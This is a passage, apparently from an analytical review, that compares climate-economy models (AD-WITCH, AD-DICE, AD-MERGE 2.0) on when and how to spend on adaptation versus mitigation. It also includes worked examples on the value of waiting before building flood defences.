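Under the target, the world spends about 190 times as much on mitigation as on adaptation in 2030, about 12 times as much in 2050 and twice as much in 2100. Mitigation cuts adaptation spending by roughly half from mid-century onwards, but adaptation still costs a trillion dollars a year in 2100.

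These figures only weakly support the title of the paper, *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*. When regions can adapt, they spend about 9% more on mitigation over the century ($32.3 trillion instead of $29.6 trillion, discounted at 3%). The modellers attribute this to regions that can adapt tolerating more damage, and therefore more emissions, so they must cut more to meet the target. The total cost of mitigation, adaptation and residual damage falls only slightly, from $65.7 trillion to $65.4 trillion, because a $2.2 trillion loss for rich countries offsets most of the $2.5 trillion gain for developing ones. The saving also comes late, since the yearly total is slightly higher with adaptation than without it in 2030 and 2050.

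Without mitigation, specific capacity, which includes research and early warning, takes 44% of the adaptation budget in 2030 and 16% in 2100. Of the other two items, protective capital is larger until 2085, when reactive spending overtakes it. According to Bosello and colleagues, planners have to start on protective capital first because it needs at least five years to become useful. They say that damage later grows so fast that planners need more and more reactive spending to deal with whatever the capital doesn't prevent.

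Another reason is probably that the comparison is between yearly spending on a stock and yearly spending on a flow. While a region is building up its walls, it pays for new ones as well as for wear on the old ones. In the 2010 study, investment in protective capital grows by about a quarter each year between 2035 and 2050, and by about 6% a year after that. If the stock itself grew at those rates and depreciated by 10% a year, the region would have to invest about 35 cents for every dollar of existing capital in the first period and 16 cents in the second. Protective capital would then take a falling share of the budget even if it kept providing the same share of the protection.

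The target makes little difference to the mix of adaptation spending. In discounted dollars over the century, protective capital accounts for 38% of spending with the target and 41% without it. Specific capacity accounts for 27% with the target and 24% without it, and reactive spending for about 35% in both cases.

### Rich and poor regions

Both studies divide the world into members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and all other countries. In the main run of the 2010 study, developing countries spend $59 trillion on adaptation over the century and rich countries spend $14 trillion. Rich countries put 88% of that spending into protective capital and 10% into reactive measures. In developing countries the shares are 43% and 57%.

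Developing countries also start earlier. They account for $76 billion of the $78 billion that the world spends in 2050, because climate damage reaches them sooner and costs them more. Even in these countries, protective capital comes before reactive spending, whose share grows large only in the second half of the century.

Bosello and colleagues explain the different mixes partly by the kind of damage each group suffers. Rich countries stand to lose coastal land and infrastructure, which only durable works can protect. Developing countries suffer more in farming, health and energy use, where the modellers consider reactive measures more effective. This explanation does not fit well with the cost estimates behind the model. For the seven poorer regions, reactive measures make up only about 4% of the adaptation costs that the modellers collected from published studies for a doubling of carbon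 dioxide. Most of the rest is irrigation and other water supply, which the model counts as protective capital. The high reactive share in developing countries therefore comes from how the model extends those estimates to later decades and higher temperatures, rather than from observed data.

The other part of the explanation is income. Rich countries can more easily give up consumption now for protection later, whereas scarcity forces poor countries "to act in emergency". The timing rule shows how this could work in the model. AD-WITCH measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption per person, so a planner's interest rate is roughly the pure rate of time preference plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Suppose the pure rate is 3%, and consumption per person grows by 4% a year in a poor region and 1% in a rich one. The planner's interest rate is then 7% in the poor region and 4%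 in the rich one. With depreciation of 10% and a five-year lead time, a dollar of protective capital has to avoid about 24 cents of damage a year to be worth building in the poor region, but only 17 cents in the rich one. The interest rate hardly affects reactive spending, because its benefit comes at once.

The runs with other discount rates support this account. Doubling the damage and lowering the pure rate to 0.1% together raise the share of protective capital in developing countries from 43% to 51%. In the 2012–13 study, Bosello and colleagues tested the two changes separately for a world without mitigation. Doubling the damage raises reactive spending in 2100 by 105% and protective capital by 97%, so it slightly favours reactive measures. Lowering the rate raises protective capital by 37% and specific capacity by 49%, but reactive spending by only 6%.

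In that study, developing countries spend about $2 trillion on protective capital and about the same on reactive measures, after discounting. They also spend more than twice as much as rich countries on specific capacity. Without mitigation, adaptation costs them the equivalent of $500 billion a year over the century, or 0.48% of their output, compared with 0.22% in rich countries.

It isn't clear that developing countries could pay for the protection the plan assumes. According to the 2010 study, rich countries would have to transfer $470 billion a year to them for both groups to spend the same share of their output on adaptation. Total development aid in 2007 was about $100 billion. If the money doesn't come, developing countries will build less protection and suffer more of the damage.

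### What each kind of adaptation contributes

In the main run, adaptation avoids about $14 trillion of damage at a cost of $8 trillion, both discounted at 3% up to 2105, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.73. With doubled damage, the ratio rises to 2.63. To find out how much each kind of adaptation matters, Bosello and colleagues removed one kind at a time and let the planner optimise the other two. The ratios below are for the remaining two kinds together, not for each kind by itself.

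| Plan | Benefit-cost ratio, world | Change, world | Change, rich countries | Change, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 1.73 | – | – | – |
| Without reactive spending | 1.02 | −41% | −29% | −48% |
| Without protective capital | 1.30 | −24% | −72% | −24% |
| Without research | 1.72 | −0.4% | −2% | −0.1% |

Bosello and colleagues conclude that a government able to afford only one kind of adaptation should choose reactive measures, or protective capital if the country is rich. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every plan in it still includes two kinds. A planner without reactive measures avoids only about $0.8 trillion of damage, compared with $14 trillion in the full plan. Such a planner gives up on most adaptation, which reflects how the model links the kinds together more than how well sea walls work.

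Because of the elasticities in the 2010 equations, a region with no protective capital would get no benefit from reactive spending either. The modellers must have left some capital in place or changed the equation to obtain a ratio of 1.30, and the result depends on which they did. The ratios also cover the whole century, so a government can't use them to decide when to spend the money.

These figures cover only adaptation that a planner pays for. People also adapt because prices change, for example when a poor harvest makes a crop more expensive and farmers elsewhere plant more of it. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2012), in *Market and Policy Driven Adaptation to Climate Change*, estimated these adjustments with a separate model of trade between regions and industries. When they lowered the damage in AD-WITCH to account for them, planned adaptation in 2100 fell by about half, to $1.5 trillion,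 and almost all of it was in developing countries. The benefit-cost ratio barely changed, at 1.69. The trade model assumes that workers and companies can adjust without cost, so the real saving is probably smaller.

Research appears to have almost no value in the table, but in the 2012–13 study the category that contains it receives a quarter of all adaptation spending. The difference comes from how the studies model research, not from new evidence about crops or vaccines. In the 2010 study, research could improve only reactive measures, and the planner spent just $0.38 trillion on it over the century. Bosello and colleagues had warned in 2009 that its low value "depends on the way it is modeled".

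Moving research into specific capacity made it useful for protective capital too. The modellers also assumed a much larger budget for the new category, and the large spending on it in the later decades results mostly from that assumption.

The early start on specific capacity is more of a result. Specific capacity depreciates more slowly than protective capital, so under the timing rule a planner pays for it sooner. Bosello and colleagues add that having capacity first is useful because it makes later measures work better. But the early sums are small. Specific capacity's 44% share in 2030 amounts to less than $4 billion. By 2100 its share has fallen to 16%, but it costs $374 billion.

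### How much of the timing comes from the assumptions

Bosello and colleagues explain that mitigation has to come first because the climate and the energy system respond to it slowly. Adaptation can wait because it works within five years in the model and damage doesn't become large until after 2030.

It is well established that the climate and the energy system change slowly. The early start of mitigation in the 2010 study is also a real finding, because the planner could have waited and chose not to. But the mitigation effort is much smaller than the phrase "mitigation comes first" would probably suggest. It costs $4 trillion over the century, an average of about $45 billion a year, and yearly spending on adaptation passes that average by 2050. Emissions stay above 80% of their level without any policy, and the world still warms by 3°C to 3.4°C.

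The 2012–13 study has a bigger mitigation effort, but the modellers imposed it. Mitigation costs $1,149 billion in 2030 alone, more than a quarter of what the free planner spends in the whole century. The total cost of mitigation, adaptation and residual damage up to 2100, discounted at 3%, is $65.4 trillion with the target and $43.9 trillion without any mitigation. A planner who cared only about those costs would reject the target. The comparison somewhat understates the benefits of mitigation because it stops at 2100, when the target has just begun to lower the yearly total. It also leaves out catastrophic damage, the modellers' main reason for strict targets.

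Bosello and colleagues conclude from this study that the possibility of adapting doesn't justify postponing mitigation. The set-up makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because regions have to meet the target and can't choose to adapt instead, however cheap adaptation is. But the target doesn't fix how they spread the emission cuts over the century, so the immediate start is still partly a finding. It results from the energy system being slow to change.

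The five-year lead time for adaptation is also an assumption. The modellers argue that even slow coastal works take effect sooner than emission cuts. If so, mitigation should start before adaptation, but a particular sea wall can't necessarily wait until the 2030s. The assumption may not affect the results much, because when damage grows smoothly, a longer lead time brings the payment forward by only a few years under the timing rule.

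The low early damage matters much more. The next table shows total adaptation spending without mitigation, which is the sum of the figures Bosello and colleagues report for protective measures and specific capacity.

| Run, $ billion per year | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard damage, 3% rate | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2,331 |
| Standard damage, 0.1% rate | 0.0 | 2.1 | 29 | 2,934 |
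| Doubled damage, 3% rate | 0.8 | 15 | 97 | 4,528 |
| Doubled damage, 0.1% rate | 3.4 | 45 | 217 | 5,485 |

Doubling the damage roughly doubles adaptation spending in 2100, but it multiplies spending by almost twelve in 2030 and by more than forty in 2020. Adding the lower discount rate raises 2030 spending to 26 times its level in the standard run. The amount of adaptation is far less certain in the early decades than at the end of the century. Most of the spending still comes late in every run, because damage and the economy both keep growing.

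Bosello and colleagues ran a more direct test in the appendix to the 2009 report. They adjusted the damage function so that some damage occurs from the beginning of the century, and in the same run they moved research into specific capacity. Adaptation then "starts immediately" and grows more smoothly, but protective capital still comes before reactive spending.

The modellers made both changes at once, so we can't tell from this run which one brought adaptation forward. The 2012–13 study keeps research in specific capacity, yet adaptation starts slowly again, at $0.4 billion a year in 2020. The early damage is therefore the more likely cause. If so, the finding that adaptation can wait a few decades depends mainly on how much damage the modellers assume for those decades, and their data described only the middle of the century.

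The order of the two kinds of adaptation is more robust than the starting date. Protective capital comes before reactive spending in the main run, in the run with early damage and in both groups of countries. This order follows partly from the definitions, since protective capital takes five years to work and reactive spending works at once.

Even when adaptation starts late in the simulations, the planner builds each wall before the damage it is meant to prevent. With a five-year lead time, a wall that protects a town in 2060 has to be under construction by 2055. In 2035, when adaptation has barely begun, 99% of adaptation spending goes into capital that must be built in advance. Reactive spending comes in the same period as the damage, and the model has no category for protection that arrives afterwards.

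The planner, who has perfect foresight, accepts the smaller damage of the early decades because of the cost of preventing it. In their 2012 revision, Bosello and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't treat uncertainty explicitly. AD-WITCH doesn't support a council that puts off building a wall until a flood shows that it is needed. If the wall was worth its cost, the model's planner would have ordered it at least five years before the flood.

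## Whether other models and other assumptions give the same timing

In AD-WITCH, adaptation starts late mostly because the modellers assumed little damage for the first decades. The other main result, that protective capital comes before reactive spending, was more robust in their sensitivity runs. Other models are a harder test of both results because they use different equations for costs, energy and damage. These models generally also put protective capital first, but they give different starting dates for adaptation.

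### Models with one kind of adaptation

Some of the first models to make adaptation a choice included only one kind. *Adaptation, Mitigation and “Green” R&D to Combat Global Climate Change* (Bosello 2010, first released in 2008) extends FEEM-RICE, a growth model with research and emission cuts, by letting planners invest in a stock of protective capital. The planners start cutting emissions while damage is still low and postpone adaptation until damage is substantial. Bosello found the same order with other levels of damage and other discount rates. The option to adapt reduced the need for mitigation and drew some money away from research, but it did not justify delaying emission cuts.

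In *AD-DICE*, de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2007) modelled protection as a flow instead. They split the damage function of DICE into the cost of protection and the damage that remains, and their planner chooses a new level of protection in every period. In this model, adaptation removes most of the potential cost of climate change in the earlier periods, and mitigation does in the later ones.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bosello's is about when the planner spends money and the AD-DICE result is about when that spending reduces damage. Emission cuts made in 2020 have most of their effect decades later, so adaptation has to account for most of the reduction in damage in 2030, even if mitigation received money first. But the models do disagree about the early decades, because the planners in FEEM-RICE put off adaptation while damage is low and the planner in AD-DICE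 does not.

Treating adaptation as a flow makes an early start almost automatic. In AD-DICE, the cost of protection is a share of output that rises with a power of the protection level P:

cost of protection = g × P^h

Since nothing carries over to the next period, the planner only has to minimise the sum of this cost and the residual damage, one period at a time. The sum is lowest when a little more protection would cost exactly as much as the damage it prevents:

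g × h × P^(h − 1) = gross damage

If h is greater than 1, the first bit of protection costs almost nothing, so the planner buys some as soon as there is any damage. Suppose g is 10% of output and h is 3. The planner then prevents 10% of gross damage when it is 0.3% of output, and 30% when it has grown to 2.7%.

A wall built thirty years too early has mostly worn out by the time the serious damage arrives. This gives a planner who can only build walls a reason to wait that a planner who can only run pumps does not have.

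With the same cost curve, a planner can also adapt too much. De Bruin and Dellink (2009), in *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions*, forced the planner in AD-DICE away from the best level of adaptation in several ways and found that large over-investment can be very harmful, because each further step of protection costs so much more than the last. In the example with gross damage of 2.7%, the best plan reduces the total cost to about 2.2% of output. Raising protection from 30% to 60% increases the total to 3.2%, which is worse than no protection.

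FEEM-RICE and the first AD-DICE differ in more than their kind of adaptation, so comparing them can't show how much the choice between a stock and a flow matters. A later version of AD-DICE is more informative because it includes both kinds. Its planner still starts at once and spends most of the money on protective capital, so the durability of protection can't be the whole reason for a late start.

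### Why adaptation starts earlier in AD-DICE than in AD-WITCH

Agrawala and colleagues ran that later version of AD-DICE alongside AD-WITCH. The two models have similar climate equations and similar projections of output and warming, so most of the differences in their results should come from how they treat mitigation and adaptation. Adaptation starts immediately in AD-DICE, though at a low level, but only after about 2025 in AD-WITCH. By 2100, adaptation costs 0.8% of world output in AD-DICE and 0.6% in AD-WITCH.

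The main cause is how costs change as the economy grows. In AD-WITCH, protection has a fixed price in dollars, while in AD-DICE its price grows with output. If the world economy grows by 2.5% a year, output in 2065 is 3.4 times as large as in 2015. Since the modellers fitted AD-WITCH to data for 2065 in this comparison, every measure is 3.4 times as expensive in 2015 as in 2065, relative to what it saves, and the lower damage of the early years widens the gap. The planner's reluctance to adapt before 2025 comes partly from this calculation, which uses no data on early adaptation costs.

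Agrawala and colleagues consider both assumptions defensible. They support the AD-DICE assumption by arguing that building costs tend to rise with the economy, and that a richer world will also be warmer and need more expensive measures. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the measure. The AD-DICE assumption seems to fit disease treatment better, because treatment takes the time of doctors and nurses, whose wages rise with everyone else's.

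Felgenhauer and Webster went further with their own variant of AD-DICE, in which the protection a stock provides depends on the ratio of protective capital to all other capital. As the economy adds houses and factories, the planner has to keep adding to the walls to stay as safe as before.

Capacity is another cause, because only AD-WITCH has a generic capacity that grows by itself and makes later adaptation more effective. Protective capital also depreciates faster in AD-WITCH, at 10% a year compared with 5% in AD-DICE. In the earlier timing example, this difference moved the payment by about twelve years, but damage grows faster in these models, and the results of Agrawala and colleagues held at other depreciation rates. The treatment of costs and capacity therefore looks like the better explanation, although the comparison did not change one assumption at a time.

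The energy sector mainly affects the timing of mitigation. Both models can hold greenhouse gases to the 550 target, but they spread the cost very differently. In AD-DICE, emission cuts take effect in the period of the decision, and mitigation spending rises gradually until 2200. In AD-WITCH, the energy system changes slowly, and spending is very high at the beginning and lower after 2100. This early spending depends on the model's detailed account of energy. That detail makes AD-WITCH more realistic here, since no real government can cut emissions as quickly as the AD-DICE equations allow.

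Agrawala and colleagues conclude from the AD-DICE results that adaptation deserves more weight in the early decades, because some climate change is already unavoidable. But this reasoning does not explain the difference in starting dates, which appears even when neither model has a mitigation policy.

### Similar shares for lasting protection

The two models agree much better on how the planner should divide the adaptation budget.

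| Share of adaptation spending | 2035 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AD-DICE: protective capital | Almost 80% | About 60% |
| AD-WITCH: protective capital | About 45% | About 45% |
| AD-WITCH: specific capacity | Almost 45% | About 15% |

Protective capital has a much smaller share in AD-WITCH than in AD-DICE, but only because AD-WITCH counts part of the spending separately as specific capacity. Specific capacity also lasts for years, and AD-DICE counts some of it, such as early warning systems, as protective capital. The two AD-WITCH rows together put lasting protection at about 90% of spending in 2035 and about 60% in 2100, close to the figures for AD-DICE. Reactive spending makes up the rest, so it grows from a small share to roughly 40% in both models.

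This agreement is a little more impressive because the models classify adaptation differently. AD-WITCH usually puts a whole category of damage under either anticipatory or reactive adaptation, while AD-DICE divides each category between the two. For example, coastal protection in AD-DICE includes some reactive adaptation in the form of migration.

Agrawala and colleagues note that protective capital leads in spending partly because it is more expensive. Its share of spending is therefore higher than its share of the protection, so a government can't tell from the table how much safety each kind of spending provides.

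Adaptation passes a cost-benefit test in both models. The figures below are percentages of world output between 2010 and 2100, discounted at 3%.

| | AD-DICE | AD-WITCH |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adaptation | 0.28% | 0.19% |
| Benefit of adaptation | 0.51% | 0.38% |
| Net gain | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.80 | 2.03 |

The ratios come from runs without mitigation, which leave more damage to prevent, so Agrawala and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. A planner who buys only the most worthwhile measures gets a high ratio, while one who also buys less effective measures can gain more in total despite a lower ratio. The higher ratio in AD-WITCH therefore doesn't mean that a late start is better. The ratio also depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. In the simple example with h equal to 3, the benefit of the best plan is exactly three times its cost, however large the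 damage is.

Lowering the discount rate also moves both models in the same direction. Agrawala and colleagues cut the pure rate of time preference from 3% to 0.1%, which raised total spending on adaptation and shifted it towards lasting protection. In AD-DICE, the share of protective capital rose by almost 20%, to nearly 82%. In AD-WITCH, they report that the combined share of protective capital and specific capacity rose by 10%, to almost 55%. That total is hard to reconcile with the yearly shares, which add up to about 60% or more throughout the century even with the 3% rate. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, and it matches the other AD-WITCH runs with a low rate.

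Protective capital resembles mitigation in that both cost money early and bring benefits late, so a planner who cares more about the future buys more of each. The two are also substitutes. When Agrawala and colleagues imposed the 550 target, spending on protective capital and specific capacity fell by a larger proportion than reactive spending, most clearly in AD-DICE. De Bruin also concludes from her version of the model that protective capital is a better substitute for mitigation than reactive spending is. A government that expects the world to cut emissions quickly therefore has a reason to plan fewer sea walls, while its need for reactive measures changes less.

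### How easily one kind can replace the other

The elasticity of substitution between protective capital and reactive spending is 2 in AD-DICE and 1.2 in AD-WITCH. The numbers look close, but their consequences are far apart. Suppose that the two kinds have equal weight and cost the same, and that the town council, which used to split its money evenly, can now buy only one of them. To get the same protection as before, it has to multiply its total spending by

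2^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. The formula applies only when σ is above 1. At lower values, no amount of pumping can replace the missing wall.

| Elasticity (σ) | Where it occurs | Spending needed with only one kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | The lower values in Felgenhauer and Webster | No amount is enough |
| 1.2 | AD-WITCH | 32 times as much |
| 2 | AD-DICE | Twice as much |
| 4 | The highest value in Felgenhauer and Webster | 1.26 times as much |

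In AD-DICE, then, a council that can't build a wall faces higher costs, while in AD-WITCH it can do almost nothing to make up for the missing wall. This difference comes from numbers that the modellers chose, and it explains why the two models give different advice about gaps in protection. De Bruin finds that a planner can partly make up for a restriction on one kind of adaptation, at low cost, by buying more of the other. In AD-WITCH, removing one kind sharply reduced the benefit-cost ratio of the remaining two.

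Felgenhauer and Webster tested how much such choices matter by trying five elasticities between 0.5 and 4. They also set the share of climate damage best suited to reactive spending to 20%, 49% or 80%, with protective capital better suited to the rest. In their reference case of 49%, protective capital has a higher net benefit than reactive spending throughout, because the protection lasts longer.

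The kind of damage matters more than the elasticity. When 80% of the damage suits one type of adaptation, either protective capital or reactive measures, the planner relies mainly on that type. A higher elasticity makes the planner rely on it even more, mostly in the early years. When the damage is evenly divided, the elasticity has almost no effect.

The rule that protective capital comes first therefore depends on the kind of damage a country expects. A country that expects to lose mainly coastal land should follow it, but one whose main problem is a few more cases of a treatable disease may do better to spend most of its adaptation money on treatment from the start. Felgenhauer and Webster point out that a government could misjudge which kind of damage it faces, build the wrong kind of expensive protection, and have to change its approach later.

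The third test limits how much damage reactive measures can address. A town can replace the sand on an eroding beach, for example, but beyond some rate of erosion this stops helping, however much the town spends. In the model, reactive adaptation drops quickly once damage passes such a limit. Protective capital makes up for a little of this drop when the elasticity is 4. When the elasticity is 0.5, the planner builds less protective capital, because walls are worth less without the reactive measures that complement them. In every case the planner responds with more mitigation, which keeps the damage from growing so far beyond the limit.

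The ceiling also affects the balance between anticipatory and reactive adaptation. Across twelve combinations of damage type, elasticity and ceiling, reactive spending makes up most of the adaptation budget only when 80% of the damage is suited to reactive adaptation and no ceiling applies. In two-thirds of the combinations, reactive spending is less than 10% of all climate spending.

With costs discounted at 3%, mitigation takes roughly half or more of that spending in every combination. This contradicts AD-WITCH, where a planner free to choose spent far more on adaptation than on mitigation, even after discounting. Two models from the same tradition therefore give different answers about whether mitigation or adaptation should get more money. Advice about how to divide the money is much less reliable than advice about which should start first.

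When Felgenhauer and Webster wrote, nobody had estimated the elasticity from real data, and the newest of these models, *AD-MERGE 2.0*, still doesn't use such an estimate. Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues (2026) adjust the elasticity together with other parameters until the model reproduces their benchmarks for costs and protection in each region, which gives values between about 1.7 and 2.5. With equal weights, a region limited to one kind of adaptation would need to spend between 1.6 and 2.8 times as much for the same protection, so this model is much closer to AD-DICE than to AD-WITCH. But the values come from fitting benchmarks that rest partly on judgement, not from observing what towns do when pumping becomes more expensive.

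### New damage estimates in AD-MERGE 2.0

AD-MERGE 2.0, whose final description appeared in September 2026, is the best available test of whether the older results still hold with better data. It divides the world into 15 regions, represents 36 energy technologies, and uses recent estimates of six kinds of damage: river floods, coastal floods, energy use, labour productivity, health and tourism. Like the older models, it assumes perfect foresight.

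Amirmoeini and colleagues ran a baseline without new climate policy, in which decisions ignore climate damage, and two levels of mitigation, each with and without adaptation. The costs in the table are climate damage plus adaptation spending in 2100, excluding the cost of mitigation.

| Mitigation | Warming by 2100 | Climate cost without adaptation | Climate cost with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
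| None beyond current trends | 3.6°C | About 10% of output | Not run |
| Current policies | 2.3°C to 2.4°C | 6.0% | Under 2% |
| Announced pledges, met in full | 2.0°C | 5.2% | Under 2% |

Mitigation under current policies removes about four percentage points of the cost in 2100, and adaptation removes at least four more. The benefit of adaptation is about three times its cost, a better ratio than in the older models. Even in the most favourable case, Africa and India still have residual damage of more than 3% of their output.

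In AD-MERGE 2.0, the planner adapts from 2020 onwards, and by 2030 the runs with and without adaptation already differ visibly. More of the money goes to protective capital at first, and later the two kinds of adaptation cost about the same. These results agree with AD-DICE on the starting date and with both older models on the order.

One likely reason for the early start is the shape of the damage function. In most regions, gross damage in AD-MERGE 2.0 rises almost in proportion to warming, with only a small squared term. For Africa, the published parameters give

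gross damage = 5% × T + 0.1% × T²

which is 6.4% of output at 1.25°C and 13.1% at 2.5°C. Half the warming does about half the damage in Africa and about 45% of it in India, compared with a quarter under a purely squared function. A planner in AD-MERGE 2.0 thus faces heavy losses from the first period and has no reason to wait for them to grow. This fits the AD-WITCH run in which adaptation started immediately once the modellers had added some damage to the early years.

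Results from AD-MERGE 2.0 also complicate the claim that adaptation is no reason to postpone mitigation. Under current policies, emission reductions come nearly two decades later when the planner can adapt than when adaptation is impossible, and warming in 2100 is 0.1°C higher. Amirmoeini and colleagues warn readers not to take this as a case for delay, because the model assumes that every region adapts in the best possible way. Their warning is a sensible judgement about the real world, but the planner in the model still cuts emissions more slowly. The AD-WITCH study that ruled out delay could not have found this effect, because it fixed the target in advance.

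The new model leaves out agriculture and extreme weather, so Amirmoeini and colleagues think it probably underestimates the damage. In the data behind AD-WITCH, irrigation made up 39% of adaptation costs, all of it protective capital. Including agriculture would therefore probably strengthen the early lead of protective capital, unless farmers adapted mostly by changing crops and planting dates.

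The model also works in ten-year periods, and protective capital brings benefits in the same period in which the planner pays for it. This leaves out the delay for a sea wall that takes fifteen years to plan and build. The results for the 2020s describe what a planner would gain if defences could be built within the decade, and Amirmoeini and colleagues call them illustrative.

### How far the agreement can be trusted

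The next table compares the three models that have both kinds of adaptation and their own set of results.

| | AD-WITCH | AD-DICE | AD-MERGE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation starts | After about 2025 | At once | At once |
| Largest item early on | Protective capital and specific capacity, about equal | Protective capital | Protective capital |
| Protective capital and reactive spending in 2100 | Roughly equal | 60% and 40% | Roughly equal |
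| Benefit-cost ratio of adaptation | 2.03 | 1.80 | About 3 |

Three models give the same order of spending, but their agreement is limited support because the two older ones are far from independent. Both use Nordhaus and Boyer's damage estimates, with the same seven categories, and take many adaptation costs from the same literature review. Agrawala and colleagues write that both treat adaptation using "virtually" the same data, and they caution that their results depend on what the models share. If the shared estimates gave too large a role to irrigation and sea walls, both models would overstate the share of protective capital, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

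The variant by Felgenhauer and Webster adds even less independent support for the usual order. They adjusted its parameters to match the ratio of protective capital to reactive spending in *Plan or React?*, so its reference case was bound to agree. Their experiments with other kinds of damage and other elasticities are more informative, because they show when the order changes.

The first version of AD-MERGE had the same weakness. According to Amirmoeini and colleagues, it used damage and adaptation data from the same source as AD-RICE, the regional version of AD-DICE. They add that modellers have never revised the adaptation estimates in most models, except those for sea-level rise, even where they updated the damage estimates.

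AD-MERGE 2.0 breaks this chain, so its results deserve more weight than another run of an older model would. Protective capital still leads in AD-MERGE 2.0, which uses new data and a different list of damages. But de Bruin worked on all three models, and AD-MERGE 2.0 keeps the equations of the older ones, including the CES function and the formula for residual damage. There is also little outside evidence. Amirmoeini and colleagues compared their adaptation costs for 2035 with figures from the United Nations Environment Programme and found a similar, though not identical, ranking of regions. This gives some support for how the costs differ between regions, but it doesn't test when the money should be spent.

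The early lead of protective capital also follows partly from the equations that all three models share, because a stock has to be built up before it can be used. New data did not overturn the result, although they could have, for instance by showing that most damage is better handled by reactive measures.

The starting date does not have the same support. It shifts by more than a decade depending on the treatment of costs and the damage assumed for the early years, and the newest estimates favour starting now. A government that cites these models to justify delaying adaptation until mid-century would be relying only on AD-WITCH, and on the part of it supported by the least data.

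None of the models can show how a planner should act when the damage is uncertain. Felgenhauer and Webster expect that uncertainty about when reactive measures will reach their limit would lead a planner to spend more on mitigation and protective capital beforehand, but they left that calculation to later work.

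## What changes when the damage is uncertain

The planners in AD-WITCH, AD-DICE and AD-MERGE 2.0 have perfect foresight, so even their "reactive" spending goes on damage they expected from the start. Bosello and colleagues find that large adaptation spending should come a few decades after mitigation, but this delay is not caused by waiting for evidence.

In practice, a council that puts off building a sea wall usually does so because it may not need one. Whether this is wise depends on what the council could learn by waiting and how much worse off the delay could leave it. Economists study this with models in which the planner starts out unsure how large the damage will be and either learns more later or has to act without ever finding out.

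### What waiting for evidence is worth

Suppose the town's wall costs $20 million and the council thinks there is an even chance that the sea will rise quickly. If it does, floods will cost the town $10 million a year from year 15 onwards, and the wall would prevent all of that. If it doesn't, the wall will be useless, and the council can't get its money back. The council will learn which is happening from tide gauges in year 10. The discount rate is 3%, and upkeep is negligible.

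If the council compares only building now with never building, building now looks much better. Never building has an expected cost of $107 million in today's money, against $20 million for the wall. Building now would still be the better of the two even if the chance of a fast rise were only 10%.

But the council can wait until year 10 and build only if the gauges show a fast rise. If construction takes five years, the wall is ready just as the floods begin. An even chance of paying $20 million in ten years has an expected cost of $7.4 million today, so waiting saves $12.6 million compared with building now. About $5.1 million of this is interest, which the council would save by waiting even if it knew it needed the wall. The other $7.4 million is the option value, the gain from deciding after the evidence arrives.

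Now suppose the wall takes twelve years to build. If the council orders it today, it will be ready in year 12, before the floods start, but if the council waits until year 10, it won't be ready until year 22, after seven years of floods. The expected cost of waiting rises to $27.4 million, so building now is cheaper, even though the council knows no more about the sea than before. The table shows the result for other lead times.

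| Lead time | Years of flooding if the council waits and the sea rises fast | Expected cost of waiting | Building now is cheaper if the chance of a fast rise is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 0 | $7.4 million | Never cheaper |
| 8 years | 3 | $16.5 million | 61% |
| 12 years | 7 | $27.4 million | 36% |
| 15 years | 10 | $34.8 million | 29% |

The general rule for this example is that waiting is cheaper as long as

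chance of harm × (later cost of the wall + damage before it is ready) < cost of the wall today

with everything in today's money. The size of the harm affects the answer only if waiting leaves the town exposed. With a twelve-year lead time and floods that cost $4 million a year instead of $10 million, the council should wait unless it puts the chance of a fast rise above 65%. With a five-year lead time, it should wait however bad the floods would be.

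The example also assumes that the evidence arrives on schedule and is conclusive. If the gauge readings were still inconclusive in year 10, a council whose wall takes twelve years to build would have to order it anyway, and waiting would have an expected cost of $34.9 million. The evidence could well be this slow, since climate scientists may need another 20 to 50 years to learn much about some important aspects of climate change.

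### Paying to keep the choice open

The council could also do only the preparation now. Suppose it spends $3 million on the survey, the permits and a foundation. This cuts the remaining construction time from twelve years to five and leaves $18 million to pay if the town needs the wall. The expected cost is $9.7 million, less than half the cost of building now and about a third of the cost of waiting. Preparing is better than waiting if the chance of a fast rise is above about 7%. It is also better than building the whole wall now, whatever the chance, because most of the money isn't due for ten years.

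*The resilience approach to climate adaptation applied for flood risk* (Gersonius, 2012) examines methods for designing defences that engineers can adjust later. The usual cost-benefit method uses a single climate scenario and assumes that the authorities will stick to one investment plan. It therefore assigns no value to a design that leaves room to raise the wall later.

One alternative, real options analysis, puts a price on this flexibility. It requires a probability for each possible future, and Gersonius notes that many climate scientists don't think they can give one yet. The thesis's scenarios for the Dutch coast range from 0.35 to 0.85 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. *Optimal Adaptation to Uncertain Climate Change* (2022) also points out that real options methods usually assume new information arrives through a particular kind of random process, and that information about the climate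 is unlikely to arrive that way.

Another method uses almost no probabilities. Engineers work out how much sea-level rise the existing defence can take before it falls below the required standard. They then use the scenarios to estimate when that might happen, and the authorities plan to have the next measure in place before that date. Gersonius points out that the simplest form of this method has no clear procedure for finding the best sequence of measures. But the authorities can use it to estimate how long they can wait, which a town with a twelve-year lead time needs to know.

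Some measures are worth paying for whatever happens to the climate. If clearing the storm drains already saves more than it costs in an ordinary year, the council has nothing to gain by waiting for tide-gauge readings. Lecocq and Shalizi warn against relying too much on such measures. A development programme that protects farmers from today's weather may not be enough if floods that used to come once a century start to come every decade.

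### When nobody knows where the damage will fall

The council is unsure whether the harm will come, but a national government may be confident that a disaster is coming without knowing which region it will hit. Lecocq and Shalizi study this second case with a planner who minimises the total cost of mitigation, adaptation and remaining damage across many regions. The planner knows only the probabilities until a certain date, then learns the true situation and can respond to it.

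Suppose that one extreme event will hit one of S regions, each with the same probability. The planner should spend on three kinds of adaptation until the last dollar prevents the following amount of damage (discounted, where the benefit comes later) if disaster strikes a region that the measure covers:

- protection for a single region, such as a sea wall: S dollars
- an advance measure that covers n of the regions, such as a weather warning service: S ÷ n dollars
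- reactive spending: 1 dollar

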